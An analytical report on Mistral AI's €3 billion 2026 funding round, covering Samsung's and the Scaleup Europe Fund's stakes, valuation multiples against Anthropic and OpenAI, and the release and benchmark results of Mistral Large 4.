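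But Samsung did not promise any memory in its announcement, which mentions memory only as one of the products that Samsung hopes to improve with Mistral's help (Samsung, 2026). Samsung does say when a deal covers supply. In March it signed a memorandum with the American chip designer AMD, and AMD (2026) stated that the two would work together on supplying HBM4, a type of fast memory, for a particular AMD processor. Samsung and Mistral may have a private understanding, but outsiders have no reason to assume one.

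A promise of memory would also be of limited use to Mistral, because it buys Nvidia systems and Nvidia obtains the fast memory for its processors. Guaranteed memory would matter much more if Mistral designed its own chips, but Mensch had said in May that the company was only testing ideas. If he goes ahead, a shareholder that both makes memory and manufactures chips for other companies could be very helpful.

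Samsung announced an agreement to use Mistral's models in its chip business. Samsung will adapt models, including Mistral Large, to its own data and run them on its own machines. The first uses it names are detecting defects and adjusting factory equipment. Both affect yield, the share of finished chips that work. A chip goes through hundreds of steps, and a small error in one can ruin many chips before anyone notices, so a model that spots the problem sooner saves money.

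Han adds that Samsung plans to introduce the models in stages, across chip design, factory data analysis and defect prediction. It may later extend this to its customers and partners. South Korea treats chip-making data as core national technology, which makes running the models inside Samsung especially attractive. A year earlier, ASML had given almost the same reason for choosing Mistral.

Samsung, like ASML, could have bought software without buying shares. It says the stake will "support long-term technology collaboration", which is vague. The stake lets Samsung, like ASML, share in any value that the joint work adds to Mistral, and it may get Samsung more attention from Mistral's engineers, who are in short supply. Samsung isn't relying only on Mistral. According to The Decoder, it was in talks with Anthropic at the same time about manufacturing a custom AI chip.

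The partnership could make it harder for Mistral to win some other customers. Samsung's competitors in memory and chip manufacturing have equally secret data and may hesitate to let engineers from a company Samsung partly owns into their factories. Running each model on the customer's own machines keeps the data separate, but the engineers still remember what they learned at each customer.

Samsung did not disclose the size of its investment (MLex, *Samsung invests in Mistral AI, adopts its AI systems for chipmaking*, 2026). According to Journal du Net, European investors supplied half of the round, which leaves €1.5 billion for Samsung and the other non-European investors, including BlackRock and Nvidia. The Financial Times' figure of €1 billion for Samsung is therefore plausible. That amount would have bought about 4.7% of Mistral, roughly half of ASML's holding.

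### The Scaleup Europe Fund

The Scaleup Europe Fund aims to raise about €5 billion to invest in European companies that are too big for ordinary start-up funding but not yet on the stock market. The Commission has committed €1 billion from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The other founding investors are mostly private institutions and pension funds. They include Novo Holdings and the state fund EIFO from Denmark, CriteriaCaixa and Santander from Spain, a group of Italian foundations and a bank, the Dutch pension fund ABP, Sweden's Wallenberg family companies and the German insurer Allianz.

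The fund had a target of €5 billion and was still raising money when it invested in Mistral. Didymus (2026), in *EIFO anchors EQT-managed European scaleup fund with €200m commitment*, reported the Danish contribution of €200 million in June. ABP committed €250 million in October, a month after Mistral's round, according to Didymus (2026), in *ABP commits €250m to EQT-run Scaleup Europe Fund*. With the Commission's share, these commitments total €1.45 billion.

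ActuIA's *EQT appointed manager of the €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund* reported in May that no French institution was among the fund's founders. The fund therefore used mostly other countries' money to buy shares in France's best-known AI company, which makes it harder to dismiss the investment as France supporting its own champion.

EQT won the contract to manage the fund in May, after an open competition. According to the European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund*, EQT chooses the investments, and the Commission takes part in governance on the same terms as the other investors but does not direct individual decisions. EQT also shares any losses, because it is putting a significant amount of its own capital into the fund, as EQT (2026) announced.

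The fund usually invests between €30 million and €300 million at a time, and it can put €500 million or more into one company over several rounds, according to EQT's *Scaleup Europe Fund*. More than half of its companies will be at an early stage. The rest will be established leaders, which EQT expects to earn returns while the younger companies mature. Mistral is clearly one of the established leaders.

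EQT did not disclose the size of the investment when it announced the deal. If the fund invested its usual maximum of €300 million, it supplied a tenth of the round and received about 1.4% of the company. That would be small for a co-lead, which is another reason not to infer much from the co-lead title.

EQT's case for investing is based on Mistral's combination of models, engineers and data centres. Lepke and colleagues argue that each part strengthens the others. Open-weight models make it easier for cautious organisations to start, engineers turn trials into working systems, and owning the computers lowers the cost of running everything. Lepke and colleagues also expect companies to move towards cheaper, single-purpose models because the most capable ones are becoming more expensive.

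One doubtful step in this argument is the claim by Lepke and colleagues that every deployment produces "operational intelligence and reusable solutions" that improve Mistral's models. Customers such as Samsung chose Mistral because their data would stay in-house. Mistral can reuse general methods and software from such projects but not the data, so it will learn less from each customer than a company that can train on what its users do.

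EQT can also give Mistral practical help. It owns one of the world's largest data-centre businesses and can introduce Mistral to customers. This help may be worth more than EQT's investment, because Mistral wants a gigawatt of capacity by 2030 and has little experience of building it.

### Why Mistral was the third investment

In July, Sifted reported that Mistral could become the fund's first investment. Instead, ICEYE became the first on 5 August, the day after the Commission finished the legal work. ICEYE's financing had become public shortly before, so the fund could join almost immediately, while Mistral was still negotiating. Lepke and colleagues call Mistral the fund's third investment but don't name the second.

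The order therefore reflects when each deal was ready, not how much EQT liked each company. Sifted was right about the talks and about the fund possibly co-leading the round, and it said only that Mistral might be the fund's first investment. After the fund's public launch in June, the European Innovation Council still expected the first investments in the autumn, and on that schedule Mistral might well have come first.

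### The argument over public money

Supporters of the fund point out that foreign investors usually lead large European rounds. Lepke and colleagues cite European Investment Bank data showing that 82% of EU scale-up deals between 2013 and 2023 involved a foreign lead investor. The European Innovation Council fears that this pattern leads to foreign control, companies moving abroad and the loss of skilled staff. It argues that no existing European fund of similar size makes direct investments of this kind, so companies have to look elsewhere.

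This is a reasonable argument for having such a fund, but Mistral is a weak example. A Dutch investor led its previous round and supplied €1.3 billion. In this round, if the fund invested its usual maximum of €300 million, other European investors supplied about €1.2 billion. Samsung, Nvidia, BlackRock and several American venture firms were also willing to invest. Mistral would very probably have raised close to €3 billion without the fund.

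The fund also did not prevent a foreign company, South Korea's Samsung, from leading the round. If outsiders had bought the fund's shares instead, their combined stake in Mistral would have been at most about 1.4 percentage points higher.

Critics can also object that the fund's two aims conflict, because the Commission wants to keep strategic companies in Europe while EQT promises to invest "on commercial grounds alone". If Mistral's shares were a good buy at this price, private investors didn't need public money alongside theirs, and otherwise the fund paid too much for a political goal. The Commission also enforces the EU's AI Act against developers like Mistral, and it now has a financial interest in one of them. EQT's independence reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

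However, the amount of EU money at risk is small. The Commission's €1 billion would be a fifth of the fund at its target size, so a €300 million investment would include about €60 million from the EU budget, or 2% of Mistral's round. The EU's portion would be higher if the fund fell short of its target. Unlike a grant, the Commission's money buys shares that can rise in value.

The best argument for the investment is that the fund can invest again in later rounds and bring in other European institutions. Mistral would need far more equity than it has raised so far to build a gigawatt of data centres. The fund's support would matter more if private investors became less enthusiastic about AI, because Mistral might then have to choose between slower growth and an American buyer. Mistral did not face that choice in September 2026, so the fund's money did more to establish a relationship than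 to fill a funding gap. A European company that needs €100 million and has only two interested investors would benefit much more from the same investment.

### PSG, Luxembourg and the balance of ownership

PSG Equity is a US growth investor, which means it buys stakes in companies that already have substantial revenue. The Next Web describes it as a shareholder since the Series C, but the September 2025 announcement of that round does not name PSG, so it may have joined later or invested too little to be listed. PSG has said less about its reasons for investing than the other two leads.

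Luxembourg now owns part of Mistral, and its reasons for investing are easier to see because its government was already a customer. They agreed on a strategic partnership in June 2025, according to the Luxembourg government's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025). Mistral AI's *Government of Luxembourg integrates AI solutions across government operations* (2026) describes work in ministries and public research institutions, and a separate contract to bring AI tools into the armed forces.

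It joins ASML, Samsung and the bank BNP Paribas, which all use Mistral's products and own its shares. Investment from customers is a good sign because they usually know the product first-hand, but their orders are weaker evidence of demand than orders from companies that don't own shares.

According to Journal du Net, Europeans hold two-thirds of Mistral's capital after the round and three-quarters of the votes on its board. The first figure can be checked against the foreign stake of less than 30% that Mensch gave in May. The round left existing shareholders with about 86%, and non-Europeans bought half of the remaining 14%:

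30% × 86% + 7% ≈ 33%

This matches the reported two-thirds for Europe almost exactly. In May, Mensch must have used "foreign" to mean from outside Europe and counted ASML as a local shareholder, because the figures add up only that way.

Europeans can hold a larger share of board votes than of equity because investors negotiate board seats separately from shares. A small investor may have a seat while a bigger one has none, and neither Samsung nor Mistral mentioned a board seat for Samsung when they announced the deal. For customers who worry about foreign control, the board matters more than the list of shareholders.

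### What the money is for

Mistral says the round will "significantly expand" its research and help it add computing capacity and customers. Journal du Net reports that Mistral plans to buy chips for training, build data centres that can serve more customers and hire sales staff for new markets, particularly India and the United States. Bergqvist, the finance chief, emphasised models and research when he spoke to Landauro and Howcroft.

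The accounts differ mainly in which use of the money they put first. Training chips are both a research and a data-centre expense, and at Mistral's scale they probably cost much more than researchers' salaries. None of the accounts breaks down the €3 billion by use, so investors outside the round can't tell how much will go into buildings and chips that could support more borrowing.

### A stock-market listing

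In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time and lists them on a stock exchange. Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft that an IPO was "always of course an optionality", that the timing was "still up in the air" and that Mistral was not currently discussing one.

Some of Mistral's shareholders will eventually want a stock market listing. Venture and growth funds have to return money to their own investors, usually within about ten years, so they need someone to buy their shares. A sale of the whole company would be difficult because the founders have majority control, Mensch has repeatedly said that Mistral isn't for sale, and a foreign takeover would undermine its main argument to customers. Funds can sell privately to other investors, but a listing is the easiest way for many of them to sell at once.

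The new shareholders seem prepared for an IPO. The Scaleup Europe Fund invests in companies up to the pre-IPO stage, and Lepke and colleagues list "capital markets experience" among the things EQT can offer Mistral. With €3 billion of new cash, though, Mistral can wait. A listing would also require it to publish regular accounts and would replace its negotiated valuation with a market price.

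## Mistral's price and revenue compared with Anthropic's and OpenAI's

Mistral's €21.3 billion valuation was worth about $24.8 billion at the exchange rate on the day of the announcement. Whether investors overpaid depends largely on how much Mistral sells. Its executives usually give a run rate, or a target for one, rather than a full year's revenue.

### Mistral's revenue

| Period | Figure | Measure | Who gave it |
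|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $20 million | latest month × 12 | Mensch, February 2026 |
| January 2026 | above $400 million | latest month × 12 | Mensch, February 2026 |
| End of 2026 (target) | $1 billion | annual recurring revenue | Mistral, February 2026 |
| End of 2026 (target) | €1 billion ($1.16 billion) | "revenue", type unclear | Mensch, May 2026 |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | $1 billion (€860 million) | annual recurring revenue | Bergqvist, September 2026 |

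Mensch gave the first two figures to the Financial Times, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*. The second, annualized revenue of $400 million, means that Mistral sold a little over $33 million in January 2026. Asplund's analysis for the research firm Sacra, *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, estimates the same annualized figure for that month, though this may only repeat Mensch's number.

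The January figure covers all sales and the year-end forecast probably covers only recurring sales, so the two may not be fully comparable. If Mensch's €1 billion meant revenue for the whole of 2026, Mistral will fall far short of that target even if Bergqvist's forecast is right.

Mistral's recognised revenue, the amount in its yearly accounts, must be well below these run rates. If monthly sales rose steadily from under $2 million in January 2025 to $33 million a year later, revenue for 2025 was between $110 million and $195 million. The lower figure assumes sales grew by the same percentage each month, and the higher one assumes they grew by the same dollar amount. On the same assumptions, revenue for 2026 would be between $660 million and $700 million if monthly sales reached $83 million in December. These estimates rest on three data points, and Mistral's accounts could differ from them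 considerably.

Mistral's growth has slowed a lot. Increasing twentyfold in a year requires average growth of about 28% a month, while going from $400 million in January to $1 billion in December requires about 9%.

Most of this growth probably comes from larger orders. The Decoder reported that Mistral had more than 100 large customers in February, and by September it had more than 125. The number of large customers thus rose by about a quarter, while the run rate must have risen by 80% or more if Mistral was on course for its target.

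### What Mistral's investors paid for each dollar of revenue

The table divides three valuations of Mistral by three versions of its run rate. The "estimated" column uses the run rate for the month before each date, again assuming steady growth between the known figures. The table converts June's €20 billion valuation at September's exchange rate.

| | Valuation | Multiple of last known run rate | Multiple of estimated run rate | Multiple of year-end run rate |
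|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, Series C | $13.8 billion | 690 (on $20 million) | 57 to 120 | about 34 (on $400 million) |
| June 2026, reported talks | $23.2 billion | 58 (on $400 million) | 38 to 42 | 23 (on $1 billion) |
| September 2026, Series D | $24.8 billion | 62 (on $400 million) | 32 to 35 | 25 (on $1 billion) |

Mistral's valuation in the September 2026 round was between 25 and 62 times its revenue, depending on which revenue figure is used. The multiple of 62 is too high because it leaves out seven months of growth, and the multiple of 25 is too low because it includes sales that Mistral had not yet made. The best estimate is 32 to 35, but it depends on Mistral reaching $1 billion in revenue by December. Dividing the valuation in euros by revenue in dollars (€21.3 billion by $1 billion) gives 21, which makes Mistral look about 14% cheaper than it was.

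The estimates also suggest that the Series D investors paid less relative to revenue than ASML did. The share price rose by about 55% in the year between the two rounds, but revenue grew by much more. Asplund's multiple of 34 for Mistral in early 2026 doesn't show this because it divides the September 2025 valuation by the January 2026 run rate. When ASML invested, Mistral's run rate was probably between 30% and 60% of its January level.

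### Anthropic's and OpenAI's spring rounds

OpenAI raised $122 billion in spring 2026 at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, according to Leprince-Ringuet.

Anthropic's revenue run rate passed $47 billion in the same month as its funding round, Quartz (2026) reported, so investors paid about 21 times revenue. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) puts its recognised revenue for the whole of 2025 at only $4.6 billion. The multiple is 210 on that figure, which reflects Anthropic's rapid growth more than its price.

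OpenAI's multiple is less certain. Asplund gives its annualised revenue as $20 billion for 2025, which makes its $852 billion valuation 43 times revenue, but sales must have grown before the round. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 50% more than in the second. Second-quarter revenue was therefore about $6.7 billion, or $27 billion at an annual rate, which suggests a lower limit of about 32 for the multiple.

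| | OpenAI, spring 2026 | Anthropic, May 2026 | Mistral, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cash | $122 billion | $65 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $852 billion | $965 billion | $24.8 billion |
| New investors' share | 14% | 7% | 14% |
| Annualised revenue | $20 billion to $27 billion | $47 billion | $0.72 billion to $0.78 billion (estimate) |
| Revenue multiple | 32 to 43 | 21 | 32 to 35 |

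Mistral's investors paid at least 50% more per dollar of revenue than Anthropic's had in May, even though Anthropic was growing faster. Anthropic's revenue run rate had more than tripled since February, when Asplund puts it at $14 billion. But Anthropic's May price soon looked cheap, so it is a harsh standard for judging other companies' prices.

### The three companies in December 2026

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Its offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and the shares closed just above $97 on the first day. On 4 December they were trading 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. At that price, Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion.

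Anthropic's latest published revenue is $17 billion for the third quarter. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% to about 47%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Annual revenue at four times that quarter's figure would be $68 billion, so Anthropic was valued at 22 times revenue at the offer price and 32 times on 4 December. It published no new revenue figures to explain the difference. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) reported that the shares traded at roughly $82 in late November and at $122.14 on 3 December. A comparison between Mistral's multiple and Anthropic's can therefore change by half in little more than a week.

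OpenAI was still private in December and planned to list in 2027. It had first sought about $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). At the end of October it cut its target to $20 billion, at a post-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, after some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that it had secured about $11 billion by early November. A month later, Forlini wrote that OpenAI was still struggling to reach the lower target. Some investors had accepted the $1.25 trillion valuation, but not enough to fill the round.

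OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini relays. OpenAI calculates this figure by adding income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Mistral calculated its February figure differently. Multiplying OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion, which allows a fairer comparison with Anthropic.

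| | Latest valuation | Third-quarter revenue × 4 | Multiple | Year-end run rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2.2 trillion (share price, 4 December) | $68 billion | 32 | | |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion (round still open) | $40 billion | 31 | $50 billion (November) | 25 |
| Mistral | $24.8 billion (September round) | $0.72 billion to $0.78 billion (estimate) | 32 to 35 | $1 billion (December forecast) | 25 |

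By this measure, investors valued a dollar of revenue almost equally at all three companies. OpenAI's run rate grew 2.5 times in 2026, from about $20 billion to $50 billion, and Mistral's would grow by the same factor if it went from $400 million to $1 billion. OpenAI's run rate was fifty times Mistral's, and all of OpenAI's growth came before October.

The close match is partly luck, because the comparison uses a forecast by Mistral, an unfinished funding round at OpenAI and Anthropic's share price on a single day. It is still enough to reject the idea that investors paid an unusual price for Mistral because it is European.

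Mistral's valuation has also fallen far behind Anthropic's. A week before the ASML deal in September 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a $13 billion round at a $183 billion valuation, about 13 times Mistral's in that deal. By September 2026 the ratio was nearly 40, as Landauro and Howcroft noted, and by early December it was nearly 90. Anthropic's faster revenue growth explains only part of the change. Its third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier, while Mistral's run rate in August was probably three to six times its level in August 2025. The rest comes from Mistral's revenue multiple, which fell from somewhere between 57 and 120 to between 32 and 35.

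### The difference in cash

The companies are valued at similar multiples of revenue but hold very different amounts of cash. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its listing and still had $131 billion of it. The listing and a private sale of shares to seven suppliers and partners, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, brought in another $119.5 billion before expenses. A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet in December.

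Mistral had raised about €6.5 billion ($7.6 billion) in total, including loans, or about 3% of what Anthropic raised. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. At that rate, the €3 billion Mistral was seeking would last four weeks.

Anthropic has nearly $900 billion of computing commitments, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), while a gigawatt of data centres, Mistral's target for 2030, would cost roughly $44 billion. Mistral doesn't need to match its rivals' spending to run a good business, because much of its work doesn't require the most capable model. But a buyer of Mistral's shares has to accept that its rivals can cut prices, hire its engineers or build ahead of demand for years, and that Mistral can't do the same.

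### Was Mistral too expensive?

The main argument that Mistral was overpriced is that it was a riskier investment than Anthropic or OpenAI, so investors would normally ask for a lower price relative to revenue. It had perhaps $750 million of annualised revenue, its growth rate had fallen sharply, and it had a small fraction of its rivals' cash. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, an article on a French site for software developers, argues that Mistral lost ground to American and Chinese competitors because it lacked computing power and money. Raising €3 billion would reduce that problem but not remove it, and Mistral said in June that it didn't have the best language models.

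An investor who bought in September and wants to earn 20% a year for five years would need Mistral to be worth about $62 billion in 2031. If Mistral's growth has slowed by then and buyers pay 10 times revenue, it would need revenue of $6.2 billion, which means growing by 44% a year from $1 billion. If Mistral also sells new shares to pay for data centres, and they make up a quarter of the company by 2031, it would need revenue of $8.2 billion and growth of 52% a year. Both rates are well below what Mistral achieved in 2026, but few companies grow that fast for five years.

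The argument in Mistral's favour is that it offers customers something its larger rivals find hard to match. Mistral is growing by selling guarantees of control, according to the same French article, and Bergqvist called it the fastest-growing company in Europe. Europe supplied about 60% of its revenue in February, according to The Decoder, and 75% in May, Mensch told French lawmakers. If both percentages use the same measure and the run rate had reached about $600 million by May, Mistral's European sales nearly doubled between February and May while its other sales stayed flat. That is hard to reconcile with Bergqvist's remark in September that growth was strong in Asia and North America, so the percentages may not be comparable, though both put most of Mistral's revenue in Europe.

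Mistral's closest competitor in this market is Cohere, a Canadian company that also installs models on customers' own systems. Asplund puts Cohere's annual recurring revenue at $240 million in 2025, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, and its valuation at $7 billion, or 29 times that revenue. This multiple is a little below Mistral's. Cohere was smaller, and the similar multiple suggests that investors value this kind of business at about 30 times revenue wherever it is based.

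Mistral's small size can make it easier to grow quickly. It would need only a modest share of what European companies and governments are likely to spend on AI to add $5 billion of revenue, whereas OpenAI would need to add $250 billion to grow by the same proportion.

On this evidence, Mistral's price was normal for a leading AI company in 2026 and somewhat high for one with its growth and resources. Anthropic offered much faster growth at a similar multiple of revenue in December, and at a much lower one in May. But a comparison with other AI companies can't show whether the whole industry is overpriced. Stan reports that US share indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day of Anthropic's listing because investors worried that it was. If the multiples of all three companies halved, Mistral would have to double its revenue to keep its valuation.

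### What would settle the question

Revenue multiples don't account for differences in profit margins. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, while Anthropic lost $567 million on $17 billion. Accounting differences limit the comparison, but they are not nearly large enough to explain the gap. Press reports of Mensch and Bergqvist's revenue figures did not include margins. Mistral probably keeps less of each dollar of revenue than a company that sells only software, because it also does custom work.

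A dollar of revenue from renting out compute is worth less to shareholders than a dollar from software, because chips are expensive and age quickly. With hypothetical gross margins of 75% on software and 40% on compute, Mistral's valuation would be 33 times gross profit if its revenue were $1 billion, all from software, and 43 times if half of that revenue came from compute. Compute could easily become half of the business. At Epoch AI's yearly cost of $8.5 million per megawatt, renting out all 77 MW at Mistral's three named sites would bring in about $650 million a year even if Mistral charged only enough to cover its costs. Outside customers have used the site near Paris since March 2026, so compute may already account for some of the year's growth.

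A run rate gives the same weight to a five-year subscription as to a project that ends next week. If Mistral delivered a single $10 million project in December and counted it in that month's sales, the run rate would rise by $120 million, or 12% of the year-end target. Strictly defined annual recurring revenue would exclude the project, so it matters how Bergqvist calculates his $1 billion. The European Compute Units that Mistral introduced in August last about five years with no early exit, and revenue committed for that long would justify a higher price.

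Dividing the estimated run rate in August by 125 customers gives about $6 million each, but large orders from a few customers could account for most of the total. The obvious concern is Microsoft, which will pay $400 million a year if its multibillion-dollar agreement is worth $2 billion over five years. That is as much as Mistral's entire run rate in January 2026. Mistral set its $1 billion target five months before it announced the agreement, so the target presumably didn't include Microsoft's money. Reaching it without that money would mean Mistral's own business is growing about as quickly as investors had hoped, while needing the money would mean they paid a software company's price for a business that increasingly rents out chips.

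## Mistral Large 4, the model released after the round

Mistral presented the €3 billion as money for frontier research. Four weeks after the round closed, it previewed Mistral Large 4, its largest model so far. Mistral had started training the model before the money arrived, so it wasn't a product of the round, but it shows what kind of model maker the investors were backing.

### The model and its terms

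Mistral opened the preview on 6 October 2026 and released the weights (the trained parameters) on 29 October. Large 4 has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, the small piece of text that a model reads or writes at one time. Some sources give 52 billion. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) explains that this figure includes the model's first and last layers. The title refers to Mistral's nickname for the model, internet slang for a fat cat.

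Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process a particular token. Large 4 sends each token through only 4 of its 128 specialised groups of parameters, plus one group that every token uses. Because the amount of computation depends on active rather than total parameters, each token takes roughly as much as it would in an ordinary model a twentieth of the size.

The saving does not extend to memory, because the whole model has to be loaded before it can answer. A compressed version fits on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). A bank can easily afford those chips, but a small company would probably rather pay Mistral to run the model. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens.

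Anyone may download, modify and use Large 4 commercially, but a company that offers it to others as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. Mistral (2025) announced its predecessor, Large 3, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such condition. The new condition makes commercial sense because, without it, a large cloud company could rent out Large 4 and keep all the income. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) pointed out that when the preview opened, the technical documentation still had "Coming soon" under both weights and licence. Early descriptions of the model as "open" were therefore premature.

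### Who paid for the training

Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that training took roughly two months and rounds the number of chips up to 4,000. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, described the site as a 10-megawatt cluster in France in an interview for *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026). This is consistent with the chip count, since 3,800 chips at about 2 kilowatts each, plus cooling, need just under 10 megawatts.

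The chips must have been in place by early August, two months before the preview and a month before the round closed, so Mistral paid for them with money from ASML's round, the data-centre loan or its own sales. Only the last three weeks of training, between the preview and the release of the weights, clearly came after the round, and they needed no new chips.

Mistral spent those weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback to favour the approaches that work. Mistral's software can run tens of thousands of attempts in parallel. These attempts produced 33 billion tokens a day, just under half of which were used for training, according to Deutscher (2026), *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap*.

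The two-month run was cheap compared with the round. At Epoch AI's yearly cost of $8.5 million per megawatt, 10 megawatts for two months costs about $14 million, or 0.4% of €3 billion. This excludes failed experiments, training data, the October training and the pay of a science team that Franzen puts at roughly 300 people. Together these probably cost much more than the run. But Mistral could repeat the run ten times for 4% of the new money. It needs billions only if it wants to train on far larger clusters or build data centres for customers.

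### The results Mistral published

The table gives the main scores that Mistral published with the preview and with the weights. GLM (Z.ai), Kimi (Moonshot), MiMo (Xiaomi), Qwen (Alibaba) and DeepSeek are Chinese. Beam (Reflection AI) and Muse Spark Open (Meta) are American.

| Test | Task | Mistral Large 4 | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | long software projects | 62% (preview) | GLM-5.3 61%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 57%, Qwen 3.8 Max 51%, Beam 44% |
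| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | programming through a command line | 41% (preview 28%) | GLM-5.3 40%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 31%, Kimi K3 21%, Muse Spark Open 6%, Beam 3% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | writing changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 19.3%, GLM-5.3 17.8%, Kimi K3 17.3%, GLM-5.3 Flash 14.2%, Beam 2.9% |
| Cyber Index | finding, reproducing and fixing security flaws | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 57%, MiMo-V2.6-Pro 56%, GLM-5.3 Flash 50%, Kimi K3 41%, GLM-5.3 36%, Beam 34% |
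| CyberGym-E2E | the same, for memory flaws in C and C++ programs | 79% | MiMo-V2.6-Pro 79%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 76%, GLM-5.3 29% (its Flash version 74%) |
| Dense 200 | finding objects in images | 42% (preview) | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 41% |

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs several of these tests, but Mistral chose which results and rivals to present. Most of the model's leads are very small. It beats the best Chinese model by one point on DeepSWE, one on Terminal-Bench and less than half a point on FrontierCode, and differences of that size can disappear when a tester changes the set-up. Franzen found that the public DeepSWE leaderboard, which uses each model's best published configuration, differs from Mistral's chart.

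The improvement on Terminal-Bench is much larger, though part of it could come from a difference in testing, because Mistral labels the preview's 28% as self-reported. Mistral's score on the Coding Agent Index, which combines several programming tests, fell from 49.8% for the preview to 48% for the released model. The preview's score was the exact average of its results on three tests. If the other two results had stayed the same, the jump on Terminal-Bench would have lifted the average to 54%. Either the model got worse at something or Artificial Analysis changed the index in between. A change to the index is more likely, because Artificial Analysis overhauled its main index that same week.

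Large 4 matches GLM-5.3 at 48% and uses 47% fewer tokens per task. This may be Mistral's most useful result, since customers pay by the token.

Mistral also asked the data company Surge to have people compare programming answers without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and to Kimi K3 in 64% of cases, and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 56%. They preferred it to Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 in only 22%. Large 4 beat the Chinese models more clearly here than anywhere in the table, but Mistral commissioned the comparison.

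### How it ranks in independent tests

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and factual reliability. The released Large 4 scores 26, according to *Mistral*, Artificial Analysis' page on the company's models. The preview scores 25, and Medium 3.5, which Mistral released in April, scores 5. Mistral's score rose 21 points in six months, partly because Large 4 has eight times as many parameters as Medium 3.5.

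Large 4 was still far behind the best models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in late October, and the best closed model was 26 points ahead of the best model with published weights, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an automated summary of an ActuIA article. The best open-weight model must therefore have scored at least 32, well above Large 4. Maier places Large 4 tenth of 23 models and notes that Mistral's own documentation ranks it behind the leading Chinese open models.

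Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the preview was also behind Chinese models before the October overhaul, scoring 38 on the old index, below open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The new version relies much more on tests with private questions or secret answers. Twelve models with published or promised weights, including Large 4, lost between 12 and 16 points, while Opus 5.5 lost none. Developers may have tuned the open models to the public tests, or the new tests may be harder in ways that hurt weaker models more. Either way, the small gap between open and closed models on the old index was misleading, and Mistral was no worse affected than its open-weight rivals.

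Mistral claimed at the preview that Large 4 was "significantly outperforming" every open-weight model from the United States or Europe. But on the new index, the preview tied with Meta's Muse Spark Open at 25. There is good evidence that Large 4 is the best European model, but much less that it has a big lead over American open-weight models.

The three weeks of extra training improved efficiency more than overall ability. The average cost of a task fell from $4.21 to $2.06, and the time fell from 40 minutes to 20. The index total rose by one point. Terminal-Bench is one of the nine tests in the index, and if all nine count equally, its 13-point gain would add about 1.4 points to the total, so the other eight results barely changed on average.

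The lower cost matters because price was the preview's main weakness. Nolan reports that comparable open models did a task for less than a quarter of the preview's cost, and LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called running costs Large 4's biggest flaw. If those rivals' costs have not changed, Large 4 still costs about twice as much.

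The closed models are also far ahead in programming, the subject Mistral emphasises most. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, almost 20 points above the released Large 4.

### Cybersecurity and misuse

Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". The cyber claim conflicts with Mistral's own chart, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also open-weight, is six points ahead on the Cyber Index. Mistral can fairly claim to be among the leaders on CyberGym-E2E, where Large 4 ties for first among the models the company lists.

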